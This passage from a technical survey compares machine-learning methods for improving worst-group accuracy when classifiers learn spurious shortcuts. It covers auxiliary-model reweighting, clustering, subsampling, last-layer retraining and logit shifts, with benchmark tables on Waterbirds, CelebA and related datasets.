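| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels for tuning, all three methods did worse than the ERM networks that Liu and colleagues had tuned for worst-group accuracy in the same paper. They found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training. These settings make memorisation more likely in both rounds.

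A small labelled validation set may be enough. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set (119 images) and 76.0% with half as many images. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with only a twentieth of the validation set (993 images). However, someone still has to know which spurious attribute to label, and in practice this is often unknown.

*Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of methods for data whose group proportions change, cites earlier work in which choosing models by average validation accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy by more than 20%. When attribute labels are unavailable, the benchmark's criterion for choosing models is accuracy on the worst class. Idrissi and colleagues likewise concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

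### Why early stopping may not be enough

Hu and colleagues argue that early stopping cannot reliably produce a good auxiliary model. Their error curves show that a network stopped too early has only partly learned the shortcut, while one trained for longer fits the bias-conflicting examples. Choosing the best stopping point requires validation data with group labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

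Echoes lets the auxiliary model train for as long as necessary but halves the weight of every misclassified example after each epoch. A bias-conflicting image that the model repeatedly misclassifies soon has too little weight for the model to memorise it. Echoes reduces weights only in classes with an error rate below a threshold (30% on UrbanCars and 50% on CelebA), because a high error rate suggests that the model has not yet learned the shortcut for that class.

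The final model trains alongside the auxiliary one and weights each image by the inverse of its weight in the auxiliary model's training, rescaled so that every class has the same total weight. Within a class, an image the auxiliary model has misclassified after ten epochs counts 1,024 times as much as one it has always classified correctly.

Hu and colleagues trained all methods for 100 epochs and reported results from the last epoch, without using validation data to choose a model. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Gender and age are both spurious attributes in the three CelebA tasks. BFFHQ is a set of face photographs with age as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. In the version used here, 0.5% of the examples are bias-conflicting.

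| Dataset and label | ERM | JTT | LfF | Echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 36.0% | 38.7% | 35.5% | 58.7% |
| CelebA, narrow eyes | 13.1% | 12.5% | 14.7% | 48.3% |
| CelebA, arched eyebrows | 9.6% | 12.8% | 14.9% | 35.5% |
| UrbanCars, type of car | 19.2% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 48.5% |
| BFFHQ, age | 35.6% | 40.8% | 33.2% | 48.8% |

This comparison puts JTT at a disadvantage because it relies on careful tuning, but it is a realistic test for someone without group labels. Echoes lowered average accuracy on several tasks, such as from 76.0% to 69.5% on the smiling task.

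Group DRO reached only 37.9% for smiling, barely more than ERM, even though it used the true group labels. This suggests that the second kind of damage was severe in this set-up. Echoes may have avoided it because its weights keep changing. As explained earlier, a weight w shifts an example's margin by log w, so each doubling of the weight adds about 0.69. If the auxiliary model keeps misclassifying an example, the shift grows steadily with the number of epochs, while margins in the simple theory grow only with the logarithm of training time. Hu and colleagues do not offer or test this explanation.

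The auxiliary model was only slightly more biased than an ordinary ERM model on new images. On UrbanCars, its accuracy on bias-conflicting test images was 45.3%, compared with 49.6% for ERM. The two models differed more in training, where the auxiliary model's error rate on bias-conflicting images stayed high.

### Smaller auxiliary models and smaller samples

An auxiliary model with little capacity cannot memorise many exceptions. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists several language-processing papers that limit the auxiliary model's capacity for this reason, and others that reduce its training data or the number of epochs. A small model should keep misclassifying bias-conflicting examples even after long training, so the stopping time matters less. However, it has to be large enough to learn the shortcut. A very small model may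 also misclassify complicated bias-aligned examples, which would then fill the error set.

*Learning from Failure* (LfF) compares its method with ReBias, whose auxiliary model has a small capacity. The training set has photographs of six actions, such as climbing, in typical locations, and the test set shows them in unusual ones. Accuracy was 51.9% for ERM, 59.7% for ReBias and 63.0% for LfF. But the methods also train their final models differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a small auxiliary model.

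Using less training data works differently, because a model cannot memorise images it has never seen. Hu and colleagues found that a network trained on 20% of UrbanCars still classified 85.2% of bias-aligned test images correctly, compared with 92.4% after training on the full set. On CelebA, accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 94.4%. An auxiliary model trained on a random fifth of Waterbirds would see about 48 bias-conflicting images and could not memorise the other 192. However, a drop of even a few percentage points in accuracy on bias-aligned images could add more than a hundred of them to the error set.

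### Clustering the outputs early in training

JTT can find an example only if the auxiliary model misclassifies it. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPARE, which uses the network's outputs instead. SPARE trains a network for one or two epochs, divides the examples of each class into clusters with similar outputs, and then trains a new network, sampling more often from the smaller clusters.

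They support this with an analysis of a wide two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. Let n(c) be the number of examples in class c, and let n(c, s) be the number of those with spurious attribute s. The contributions to the output for class c then grow in proportion to

core feature: (core strength) · n(c)

spurious attribute: (spurious strength) · [n(c, s) − n(c′, s)]

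where c′ is the other class. If both features have strength 1 and we ignore noise and constant terms, the group sizes of Waterbirds give the following relative scores. A positive score means "landbird".

| Group | Core feature | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,682 | 3,442 | 7,124 |
| Landbird on water | 3,682 | −873 | 2,809 |
| Waterbird on land | −1,113 | 3,442 | 2,329 |
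| Waterbird on water | −1,113 | −873 | −1,986 |

The network misclassifies waterbirds on land but not landbirds on water, so an error set would miss the second group. This may help to explain why JTT's error set missed so many landbirds on water, although JTT's network had trained for much longer. Landbirds on water still have much lower scores than other landbirds. In both classes, the scores for the two backgrounds differ by 4,315, so clustering within each class can separate the groups.

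SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds, 90.3% on CelebA and 76.9% on UrbanCars, compared with 83.1%, 81.5% and 55.8% for JTT in the same paper. SPARE's advantage was largest on UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes. Yang and colleagues explain that JTT finds too few minority examples and has to upweight them heavily, which can strengthen a second shortcut among those examples.

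Better identification accounts for only part of SPARE's improvement over JTT. When Yang and colleagues applied JTT's upsampling to SPARE's clusters on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, about three points higher than with JTT's own error set. SPARE's sampling method added another 5.4 points.

SPARE still uses some group information on the benchmarks, because Yang and colleagues chose the clustering epoch by how well the clusters recovered the validation groups. They considered only the first two epochs, a much narrower choice than for JTT. They also tested the method on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet with no known spurious attribute. They inspected the clusters from a few early epochs and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. The useful clusters formed later here, by epoch 8, probably because the network was not pretrained. Retraining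 raised accuracy from 80.8% to 92.3% on the frogs affected by the shortcut, while overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%.

### Training the auxiliary model on synthetic images

Diffusing DeBias (Ciranni et al., 2025) prevents the auxiliary model from memorising real training images by training it only on synthetic ones. The method first trains a diffusion model to turn random noise into images, using the original dataset and its class labels. Most waterbirds in the dataset are on water, so most of the synthetic waterbirds are too. The auxiliary model is an image classifier trained on about 1,000 synthetic images per class. It learns the shortcut and, however long it trains, usually misclassifies real images that contradict the shortcut.

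Ciranni and colleagues used this auxiliary model in two ways. In one, they estimated the groups from its mistakes and then trained a network with group DRO, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds. In the other, they used it in the LfF weight formula in place of the usual auxiliary network, which gave 91.6%. They list 78.0% for the original LfF, so most of the difference may come from the better auxiliary model. They did not use a validation set to decide when to stop training.

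They report that the auxiliary model distinguished bias-aligned from bias-conflicting images with an accuracy of 89% on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. Both figures are lower than the accuracy of calling every image bias-aligned, which would be right 95% of the time on Waterbirds and 99.5% on BFFHQ. An accuracy of 89% on Waterbirds means about 527 mistakes, of which at least 287 must be bias-aligned images, since there are only 240 bias-conflicting ones. The high worst-group accuracy suggests that these mistakes are acceptable if the model finds most of the bias-conflicting images.

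The synthetic data also contain some bias-conflicting examples. A diffusion model that reproduced the training data faithfully would put about 5% of its waterbirds on land. This should matter little when the correlation is so strong, but with a weaker one the auxiliary model would be trained on many more counterexamples. The method also needs a lot of computation. Training the diffusion model on the 19,200 images of BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, even at a resolution of 64 × 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues also warn that image quality may suffer on very small datasets.

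### Using memorisation as the signal

Kumar (August 2026) allows memorisation and uses it to find the bias-conflicting images. The method trains a network to convergence, blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. This relies on the idea that a network classifies bias-aligned images by a rule they share but fits each bias-conflicting image through details specific to that image, so blurring should change those predictions more easily.

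Blurring changed about 70% of the minority predictions on Waterbirds but only 3.5% to 7.3% of the majority predictions. Yet because the majority groups are so large, 293 of the 462 flagged images were bias-aligned.

Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network on equal samples from the four resulting sets. Waterbirds on land made up about 13% of the sampled images, compared with 1.2% in ordinary training and 25% with true group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four-fifths of the gain achieved with true group labels, which raised it to 85.8%.

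The success of balanced sampling with true labels also suggests that memorisation did only limited harm in the second round. All three networks trained for the same number of epochs, yet the sampling weights still had a large effect at the end of training.

It is less certain that the test detects memorisation. Blurring removes fine detail but preserves large shapes and colours, so it probably obscures the bird more than the background. If a network had learned to recognise waterbirds on land by their beaks or plumage, blurring would change those predictions too. The flagged images would be no less useful for rebalancing, but a changed prediction could reflect learned features of the bird rather than memorisation.

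The evidence is also preliminary. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed, did not vary the amount of blur and did not compare the method with others under the same conditions. Early results suggest that the groups are harder to separate before convergence, which would fit the memorisation explanation, but Kumar has not yet tested this systematically.

### Choosing a small training set

Fazla and Hashemi use an auxiliary model to select examples instead of weighting them. As it trains, they repeatedly give more weight to examples with low loss, which strengthens the shortcut. Each example's score is its average loss over all epochs, so a bias-conflicting example can score high even if the model eventually fits it. They keep the high-scoring examples and fill the rest of a small training set with others, chosen with the help of a second model that focuses on the core feature.

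An ERM network trained on the selected 10% of Waterbirds (about 480 images) reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 62.2% for a random 10% and 92.7% for a random selection balanced with true group labels. These results fit the earlier finding that discarding majority examples has a more lasting effect than reweighting. The final model uses no group weights, so selection avoids the problem of their effect weakening in the second round.

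### Comparing gains between papers

These results do not give a reliable ranking, because the papers start from different baselines. Reported worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds run from 57% to 73% in the papers that use it as their main baseline:

| Method | ERM in the same paper | Method | Gain in points | Group labels used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 57.3% | 80.8% | 23.5 | No |
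| SPARE | 62.6% | 91.6% | 29.0 | Yes, to choose the clustering epoch |
| Diffusing DeBias | 62.6% | 91.6% | 29.0 | No |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 86.7% | 14.1 | Yes |

Kumar's method has a larger gain than JTT but a lower final accuracy. Neither figure is enough to tell which method is better, because differences in the network, training schedule or tuning procedure could explain the gap. The gains also look smaller against stronger baselines. Fazla and Hashemi compare their 91.9% with 81.2% for a class-balanced ERM network, and the heavily tuned ERM networks of Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5%, about one point below JTT.

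Results for the same method also vary between papers. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7% in the original paper, 83.8% in the comparison by Ciranni and colleagues, and 83.1% in the one by Yang and colleagues. For LfF on coloured digits with 99.5% bias-aligned examples, Yang and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%, while Fazla and Hashemi list 77.0%.

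## Benchmarks of methods meant to work despite interpolation

Some methods let a large network fit all its training data and try to reduce the harm from memorisation by discarding part of the data beforehand, refitting the last layer afterwards, or shifting the network's outputs during training. Several match or beat regularised group DRO, but most still need a penalty, early stopping or group labels at some point.

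### Subsampling

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest before ordinary training. Unlike reweighting, this reduces the number of examples the network must memorise if it uses the core feature, as the memorisation count for Waterbirds illustrated.

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that subsampling reversed the effect of model size, so that larger models had lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and their own artificial data. The table compares networks on CelebA.

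| Network and training | Training data used | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, reweighted | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampled | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Large network, ERM | 100% | 4.6% | over 50% |

The large subsampled network was as accurate on average as the small reweighted one and much more accurate on the worst group, although it trained on only about 5,500 images. But its average error was more than double that of ordinary training.

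Hill and colleagues compared subsampling with two other ways of balancing groups: sampling rare groups more often and giving their losses more weight. With both alternatives, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Weighted losses also caused a collapse on MultiNLI and a mild decline on Waterbirds. Subsampling avoided these declines, but its average accuracy was consistently lower, which Hill and colleagues attribute to the lack of data.

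### When discarding data hurts

Discarding data by class instead of by group can remove the examples that a network needs, as happened to the landbirds on water in the experiments on model size. LaBonte and colleagues therefore discarded some data but left the classes unequal in size, then sampled the classes equally often during training. The network trains on more of the larger class than under full subsampling, with less repetition of the smaller class than under balanced sampling. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, this compromise had higher worst-group accuracy than full subsampling, balanced sampling or weighted losses. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsampling.

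Even with true group labels, discarding data does not always help. Fazla and Hashemi trained networks on all the data with balanced groups, and on a random tenth chosen to be as balanced as possible. The table gives their worst-group accuracy. MetaShift contains photographs taken in different contexts, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars.

| Dataset | All data, balanced groups | Random balanced 10% |
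|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| UrbanCars-B | 74.5% | 84.0% |
| MetaShift | 75.7% | 70.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 81.5% | 71.7% |

The poor result on Colored MNIST may be due more to the fixed size of the subset than to the lost data. Only 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting, so a 10% subset containing all of them is still 95% bias-aligned. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was also high, at 13.8 points.

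In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, subsampling did far worse than group DRO on MultiNLI. Balancing the dataset's six groups leaves about 9,100 sentence pairs, or 4% of the training data. But this loss of data cannot explain the whole gap, because reweighting all the data did hardly any better than subsampling.

### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of a classification network turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer scores each label using a weighted sum of those features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps the features of an ordinarily trained network and replaces only the last layer.

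It depends on the network having learned the core feature despite relying on the shortcut. To check this, they tested networks on photographs of birds with their usual backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on birds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94% |
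| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Birds alone | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Networks trained with a strong or perfect correlation recognised isolated birds almost as well as one trained only on isolated birds. Their failure on ordinary photographs therefore came mainly from how the last layer used the features.

Pretraining could explain this result, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images with a simple digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer, fitted to balanced data, could still identify the bottom object accurately when it was a digit or clothing. For cars and trucks, the new layer failed when the correlation was perfect but worked once 1% of the training images broke the correlation.

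DFR has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Take validation data with group labels and subsample it until the groups are equal.
3. Fit a new last layer to the features of these examples, with a penalty on the absolute size of its parameters.
4. Repeat the fit with ten random subsets and average the results.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy in brackets.

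| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

DFR used no group labels for the training set, yet it beat group DRO or came within about a point of it on every dataset except MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by four to five points on three datasets and by less than one on MultiNLI. The method also needs little tuning or compute. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune, and after computing the features once, Kirichenko and colleagues could refit the last layer on 1.2 million images within minutes on one graphics processor.

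### Why balance matters again in the last layer

The network has not memorised held-out examples, so a last layer that relies on the shortcut still misclassifies many of the minority ones. Balancing or weighting the held-out examples can therefore change the solution.

The last layer of a ResNet-50 has few parameters compared with the whole network, but it could probably still fit every image in the balanced validation set for Waterbirds, because it receives 2,048 features and the set has only a few hundred images. A regularisation penalty is therefore still necessary if the example weights are to affect the final solution. Because the penalty applies only to the last layer, it can be strong without damaging the features.

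Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, tested how much held-out data matters. They refitted the last layer of the same trained networks on balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%.

They attribute the large gap on Waterbirds to its small number of minority training images. Its smallest group has 56, compared with 1,387 on CelebA. Memorisation could also be the reason, because if the features already separate the 56 images by their peculiar details, a new last layer can use those details again. In further tests on Colored MNIST, the gap shrank towards zero as the smallest training group grew, but this would be expected under either explanation.

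Hill and colleagues provide some evidence against strong memorisation in the features. They measured how widely the features of each class spread around their average, relative to the distance between classes. Extreme fitting should make this spread vanish on the training set, but it did not, even after more than three times the usual training. The values for training and held-out data also stayed within a factor of ten of each other. However, majority examples dominate this measure, so it is of little use for judging the 56 waterbirds on land.

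Hill and colleagues found that refitting a network on held-out data brought significant gains only when that data was better balanced than the training set, and lowered accuracy when it was less balanced. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the training and held-out sets. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM networks on the held-out examples.

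On CelebA, refitting on subsampled groups consistently beat refitting with weighted losses or balanced sampling, regardless of how the network was first trained. The refitting used no explicit penalty, which may be why weighting examples was less effective than discarding data.

Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, avoids group labels in the refitting step by using the network's mistakes on held-out data. Each example's weight is proportional to

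exp(−γ · p) / n(y)

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label, n(y) is the number of held-out examples in the class and γ is a tuned constant. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. The examples must be held out, because memorisation would otherwise push p close to 1 for nearly all of them. Hill and colleagues interpret AFR as an indirect way of balancing groups. It has reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, with group labels used only to choose settings.

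### Learning the example weights

Balancing gives every example in a group the same weight. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, instead learn a separate weight for each example. They hold out part of the training data, such as 10%, and train the network on the rest until it converges. They then refit the last layer on the held-out part, adjusting the example weights so that the refitted layer does well on a small target set with group labels.

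To adjust a weight, they need to know how it affects the solution. Let ψ be the parameters of the last layer, chosen to minimise

Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(ψ) + λ‖ψ‖²

At the minimum, the gradient is zero. A slight increase in wᵢ adds some of the gradient ∇ℓᵢ, and ψ has to move to cancel it:

dψ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective, which describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. If L is the loss on the target set, its response to the weight is

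dL/dwᵢ = −∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

This quantity is called an influence function. A negative value means that more weight on example i would reduce the target loss, so the method increases wᵢ. It repeats this update after each refit and, like group DRO, prioritises the groups with the highest loss.

The penalty guarantees that H has an inverse and that the problem has a single solution. It also keeps H⁻¹ bounded, so an example with almost no gradient has almost no influence, whatever its weight. Qiao and colleagues keep the reweighted examples out of the first training stage because the weights would otherwise make no meaningful difference. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is feasible for one layer but would be far too demanding for a whole network.

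The table compares worst-group accuracies. MAPLE, an earlier method, also learns example weights, but it retrains the whole network and estimates each weight's effect from the last training step alone.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | 91.7% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 64.1% | 79.1% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
| Learned weights without H⁻¹ | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% |
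| Learned weights with H⁻¹ | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Learned weights improved on DFR by 3.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments, made no difference on Waterbirds and did slightly worse on CelebA. Leaving out H⁻¹ lowered scores by about three points on average, so the accuracy of the influence estimate matters.

The best weights had different totals for different groups and varied widely within groups. This helped with mislabelled data. When Qiao and colleagues mislabelled up to 40% of the held-out examples, worst-group accuracy declined only slightly, because nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero, whereas standard group weights would have amplified those errors.

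The method uses the same group-labelled validation data as DFR but has to split it into one half for the target set and one half for choosing the model. Using the same examples for both easily leads to overfitting. Qiao and colleagues also acknowledge that average accuracy falls, as it does with most methods of this kind.

### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues try to stop the network from learning the shortcut in the first place. Their method, memorisation-aware training or MAT, uses held-out predictions to shift the network's logits during training. If f(x) is the list of logits for an input and p̄(x) the list of held-out probabilities, the loss on example i is

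cross-entropy( softmax[ f(xᵢ) + log p̄(xᵢ) ], yᵢ )

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With two labels, the loss is the ordinary logistic loss with log(p/(1 − p)) added to the margin, where p is the held-out probability of the correct label. After training, the network predicts without this added term.

The method splits the training set randomly in half, trains a deliberately biased model on each half, and uses each model to predict the labels of the other half. This gives a held-out prediction for every training example. A model may memorise every bias-conflicting example in its own half, but this does not affect its predictions for the other half.

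These predictions can be overconfident, so MAT calibrates them using the true training labels. Suppose the two models rely entirely on the background and always predict "landbird" for a land background. In the Waterbirds training set, 3,498 of the 3,554 birds on land backgrounds are landbirds, so the calibrated probability of "landbird" is 98.4%, not 100%. The same calculation gives the following shifts:

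| Group | Held-out probability of correct label | Shift in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.4% | +4.1 |
| Landbird on water | 14.8% | −1.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6% | −4.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 85.2% | +1.7 |

In this idealised case, the shift already contains all the information the background gives about the label, so the network can reduce its loss further only by using the bird or by memorising. A landbird on land starts with a low loss, while a waterbird on land keeps a substantial loss until its own margin is well above 4.1.

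At large margins, MAT's logit shifts give a waterbird on land about 3,900 times as much influence as a landbird on land with the same margin, compared with 62.5 times under group reweighting. But the shifts are additive, and their effect still fades as margins grow. Bayat and colleagues stopped training early, based on worst-group validation accuracy, so their benchmark results do not show that MAT works at full interpolation.

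The table gives worst-group accuracy, and the figures for the other methods come mostly from their original papers. The two half-data models come from cross-risk minimisation (XRM). In the comparison, XRM uses their mistakes to guess the groups and then trains with group DRO.

| Method | Group labels for validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
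| Earlier logit correction | Yes | 90.5% | 88.1% | – | 70.3% |
| AFR | Yes | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| MAT | Yes | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| ERM | No | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| XRM with group DRO | No | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT | No | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With group labels for validation, MAT had the best results on three datasets but was more than two points behind AFR and the earlier logit correction on Waterbirds. Without those labels, it did about as well as XRM with group DRO on three datasets but was four points worse on CivilComments, where it barely improved on ERM. MAT and XRM use the same models trained on half the data, so most of the gain seems to come from the held-out predictions and not from how MAT uses them.

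With validation labels, MAT's average accuracy was about three points lower than ERM's on CelebA and MultiNLI and seven points lower on Waterbirds, but slightly higher on CivilComments. MAT also requires training two models, each on half the data, before the final network.

### Selecting data by two kinds of difficulty

Fazla and Hashemi's data selection method combines a similar logit shift with subsampling. It needs no group labels, because it separately estimates how hard each example's spurious attribute and core feature are to learn.

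The first network, the auxiliary model described earlier, learns the shortcut. After each epoch, example i gets the weight

exp(−ℓᵢ / median loss)

An example with almost no loss gets a weight near 1, while one with five times the median loss gets 0.007. The first network is therefore unlikely to memorise the exceptions. A second network then trains with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its logits, which pushes it towards the core feature. This resembles MAT, except that the first network has trained on the same examples as the second.

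Each example's two scores are its average losses in the two networks. The method first takes the examples with high losses in the shortcut network, then uses the core scores to fill the remaining places. It picks examples evenly across the range of core difficulty if the subset is small, and those with the easiest core features if it is larger, because a simple background combined with a hard-to-recognise bird makes a network especially likely to learn the shortcut.

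The paper reports an improvement on Waterbirds of 11.3 points in the introduction and 10.4 in the results section. Neither figure matches the table, where accuracy rises from 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the data to 91.9% for ERM on the selected 10%. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

To check whether two scores are better than one, Fazla and Hashemi compared their method with several established ways of selecting data. One of these, EL2N, measures how far an example's predicted probabilities are from its label. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

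| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, balanced classes | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| 10% with highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% selected by two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, a single score worked nearly as well as the two together, and a more elaborate method combining EL2N with image similarity reached 90.4%. The two scores had a much larger advantage on Colored MNIST and UrbanCars-B. They also appear to measure what they should. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the hardest core features, the core scores closely matched those from a network trained on birds without backgrounds (cosine similarity 0.92).

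The whole procedure still takes a lot of compute, even though the final model trains on only a tenth of the data, because both scoring networks first have to train on the full dataset. That compute is easier to justify if researchers reuse the selected data for several models.

### Rankings and label requirements

Wang, Li and colleagues grouped published results by how each method uses group labels. The table gives average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. It also includes averages for MAT and subsampling, based on results from Bayat and colleagues and from Idrissi and colleagues.

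| Method | Group labels for training set | Group labels for validation set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO | No | No | 83.1% |
| MAT | No | No | 82.0% |
| Just Train Twice | No | To choose settings | 79.0% |
| AFR | No | To choose settings | 80.4% |
| MAT | No | To choose settings | 84.2% |
| Subsampling | Yes | To choose settings | 82.2% |
| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings | 83.4% |
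| DFR | No | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 83.8% |
| Learned weights | No | To learn weights and choose settings | 83.9% |
| ProME | No | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 87.0% |

Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a ranking under one protocol. Each figure comes from its own training and tuning procedure, with the comparison problems described earlier, and the papers do not all define the CivilComments groups in the same way. Most of ProME's lead over DFR and learned weights comes from CivilComments, where it scored 78.7%, compared with 70.1% for DFR and 71.7% for learned weights. The next-best result on that dataset was MAT's 74.0%. On Waterbirds, ProME was only 0.2 points ahead of DFR and learned weights.

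ProME trains a network for five epochs and then measures how much closer each example's features are to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It splits the training set at the median of this measure. On Waterbirds, even a perfect split would leave the lower half 90% bias-aligned. ProME then continues training with penalties for performing differently on the two halves, refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on balanced validation data, and keeps the best one.

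Wang, Li and colleagues also compared four versions of the first stage under the same conditions on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| How the training set was split | Penalties | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| By features | Yes | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| By loss | Yes | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| By features | No | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| By features of a separate, fixed network | Yes | 69.0% | 90.6% |

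Refitting the last layer on balanced data reduced the spread between versions from 12.2 points to 1.3, which is within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, the spread fell from 10.0 points to 0.3. The special training therefore added little after refitting. Choosing among several saved networks may matter more, since it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 86.9% to over 89%.

Fazla and Hashemi come closer to comparing the methods under one protocol on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, where they report new results for every method. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

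| Method | Group labels | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, balanced classes | None | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| ERM, balanced groups | Training and validation | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Earlier logit correction | Validation | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| DFR | Validation | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| Data selection by two scores | None | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Group DRO, which uses the most group information, did worse than DFR and both methods based on logit shifts. On MetaShift, most standard deviations were between two and three points, so the ranking there is uncertain. The differences on UrbanCars-B are clearer, but the comparison was run by the developers of the winning method.
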